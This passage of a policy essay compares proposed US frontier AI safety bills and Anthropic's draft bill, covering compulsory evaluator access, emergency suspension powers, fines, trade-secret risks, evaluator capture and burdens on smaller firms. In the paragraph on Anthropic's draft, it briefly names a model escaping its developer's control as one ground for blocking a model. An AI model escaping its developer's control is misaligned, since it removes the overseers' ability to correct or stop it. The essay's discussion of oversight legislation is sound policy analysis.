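Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Of the three proposals, it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Jacobs stressed that states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost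 at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research lasts four months, so several pilots of that length could begin and end before the first government evaluator arrived.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its licensing system would be a good answer to the Fourth Amendment and *Cedar Point* problems, since a company would accept verifiers as a condition of releasing its model. Licensing also gives the company a reason to cooperate quickly, because it cannot release its model until the verifiers are satisfied, whereas a company under investigation that faces only a fine gains time by arguing about access. The incentive to cooperate would be weaker for a model the company was content to keep for its own use.

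The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public terms. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, its strictest duties apply to "very large" developers, those with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A verifier would continuously assess whether such a company was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, which gives the verifier wide discretion. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

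The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding certain AI safety duties, but the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

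The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day may not be enough to secure access. In Europe, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing. The Act's fine for a single violation would take more than four years to reach that amount. Withholding logs for the first six days after an incident would cost $6 million, which such a company might choose to pay if the logs were embarrassing. Kenya's Supreme Court found a better remedy when it held the missing evidence against the electoral commission. Congress could likewise let the regulator presume that a model is dangerous if the developer withholds the records needed to check it.

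Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess both developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws. It would also make evaluation compulsory, a real concession from a developer, but evaluators who found a serious danger that was not yet imminent could apparently do little more than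 report it.

### Arguments against compulsion

Compulsory access could put more secrets at risk. A developer that invites evaluators can choose people it trusts and end their access if something goes wrong, but a law would take away some of that control. Secrets held by a government can also be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. A single office holding every developer's training methods would attract highly skilled spies.

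Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own machines. Charnock and colleagues also list background checks and escorts among the measures that other industries use. They suggest that a company can save staff time by appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each visit. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their security. The comparison is fair for most records but weaker for training methods, so a law should let developers withhold details of those methods if they can offer other proof.

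Others worry more that a government with people inside every AI company could favour its friends, punish its critics or take the technology for its own purposes. Leicht compares government embedding with the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private firms, and prefers third-party evaluators because they put some distance between officials and the company. Their concern is a reasonable objection to the SAFE AI Act's approach, although government inspectors have worked inside American nuclear plants for decades without taking them over.

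Using private evaluators would not remove the danger if officials could informally tell them what to do. Written limits protect companies better. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are a good example, because they are limited by stated reasons, expiry dates and oversight by a judge. Anthropic had much less protection in June, when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models under export rules that Congress had written for other purposes.

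Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies they examine, a problem known as capture. Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government guarantees their access. That seems right about their incentives, but it does not account for friendships or hopes of a job at the company. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, assessed Goldman Sachs with the full authority of the state. She alleged that the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied the allegation, and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but her recordings of meetings showed colleagues reluctant to confront Goldman.

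Rotating inspectors helps, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally moved resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. Even with these measures, a developer could choose the most lenient licensed verifier. The SAFE AI Act would prevent this by using government evaluators. Leicht accepts that even under his plan the government would need some expertise, because someone has to supervise the evaluators.

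Compulsion could burden smaller firms more, relative to their size, than it burdens Google. A start-up may not have enough staff to host a team of evaluators, and heavy rules could protect the largest developers from competition. The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by developer size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. "Large" developers, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need an annual audit. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that this audit would check only whether they followed their chosen safety framework. Only the very large developers would have verifiers judge whether their safety practices were good enough.

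These limits exempt most start-ups, but spending is an imperfect measure of danger. As training gets cheaper, a company that spends $2 billion may build a model as capable as one that cost a competitor $10 billion a few years earlier. According to the July summary, the regulator could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower them. Congress might therefore have to amend the law before a verifier could enter a smaller company that has an equally dangerous model.
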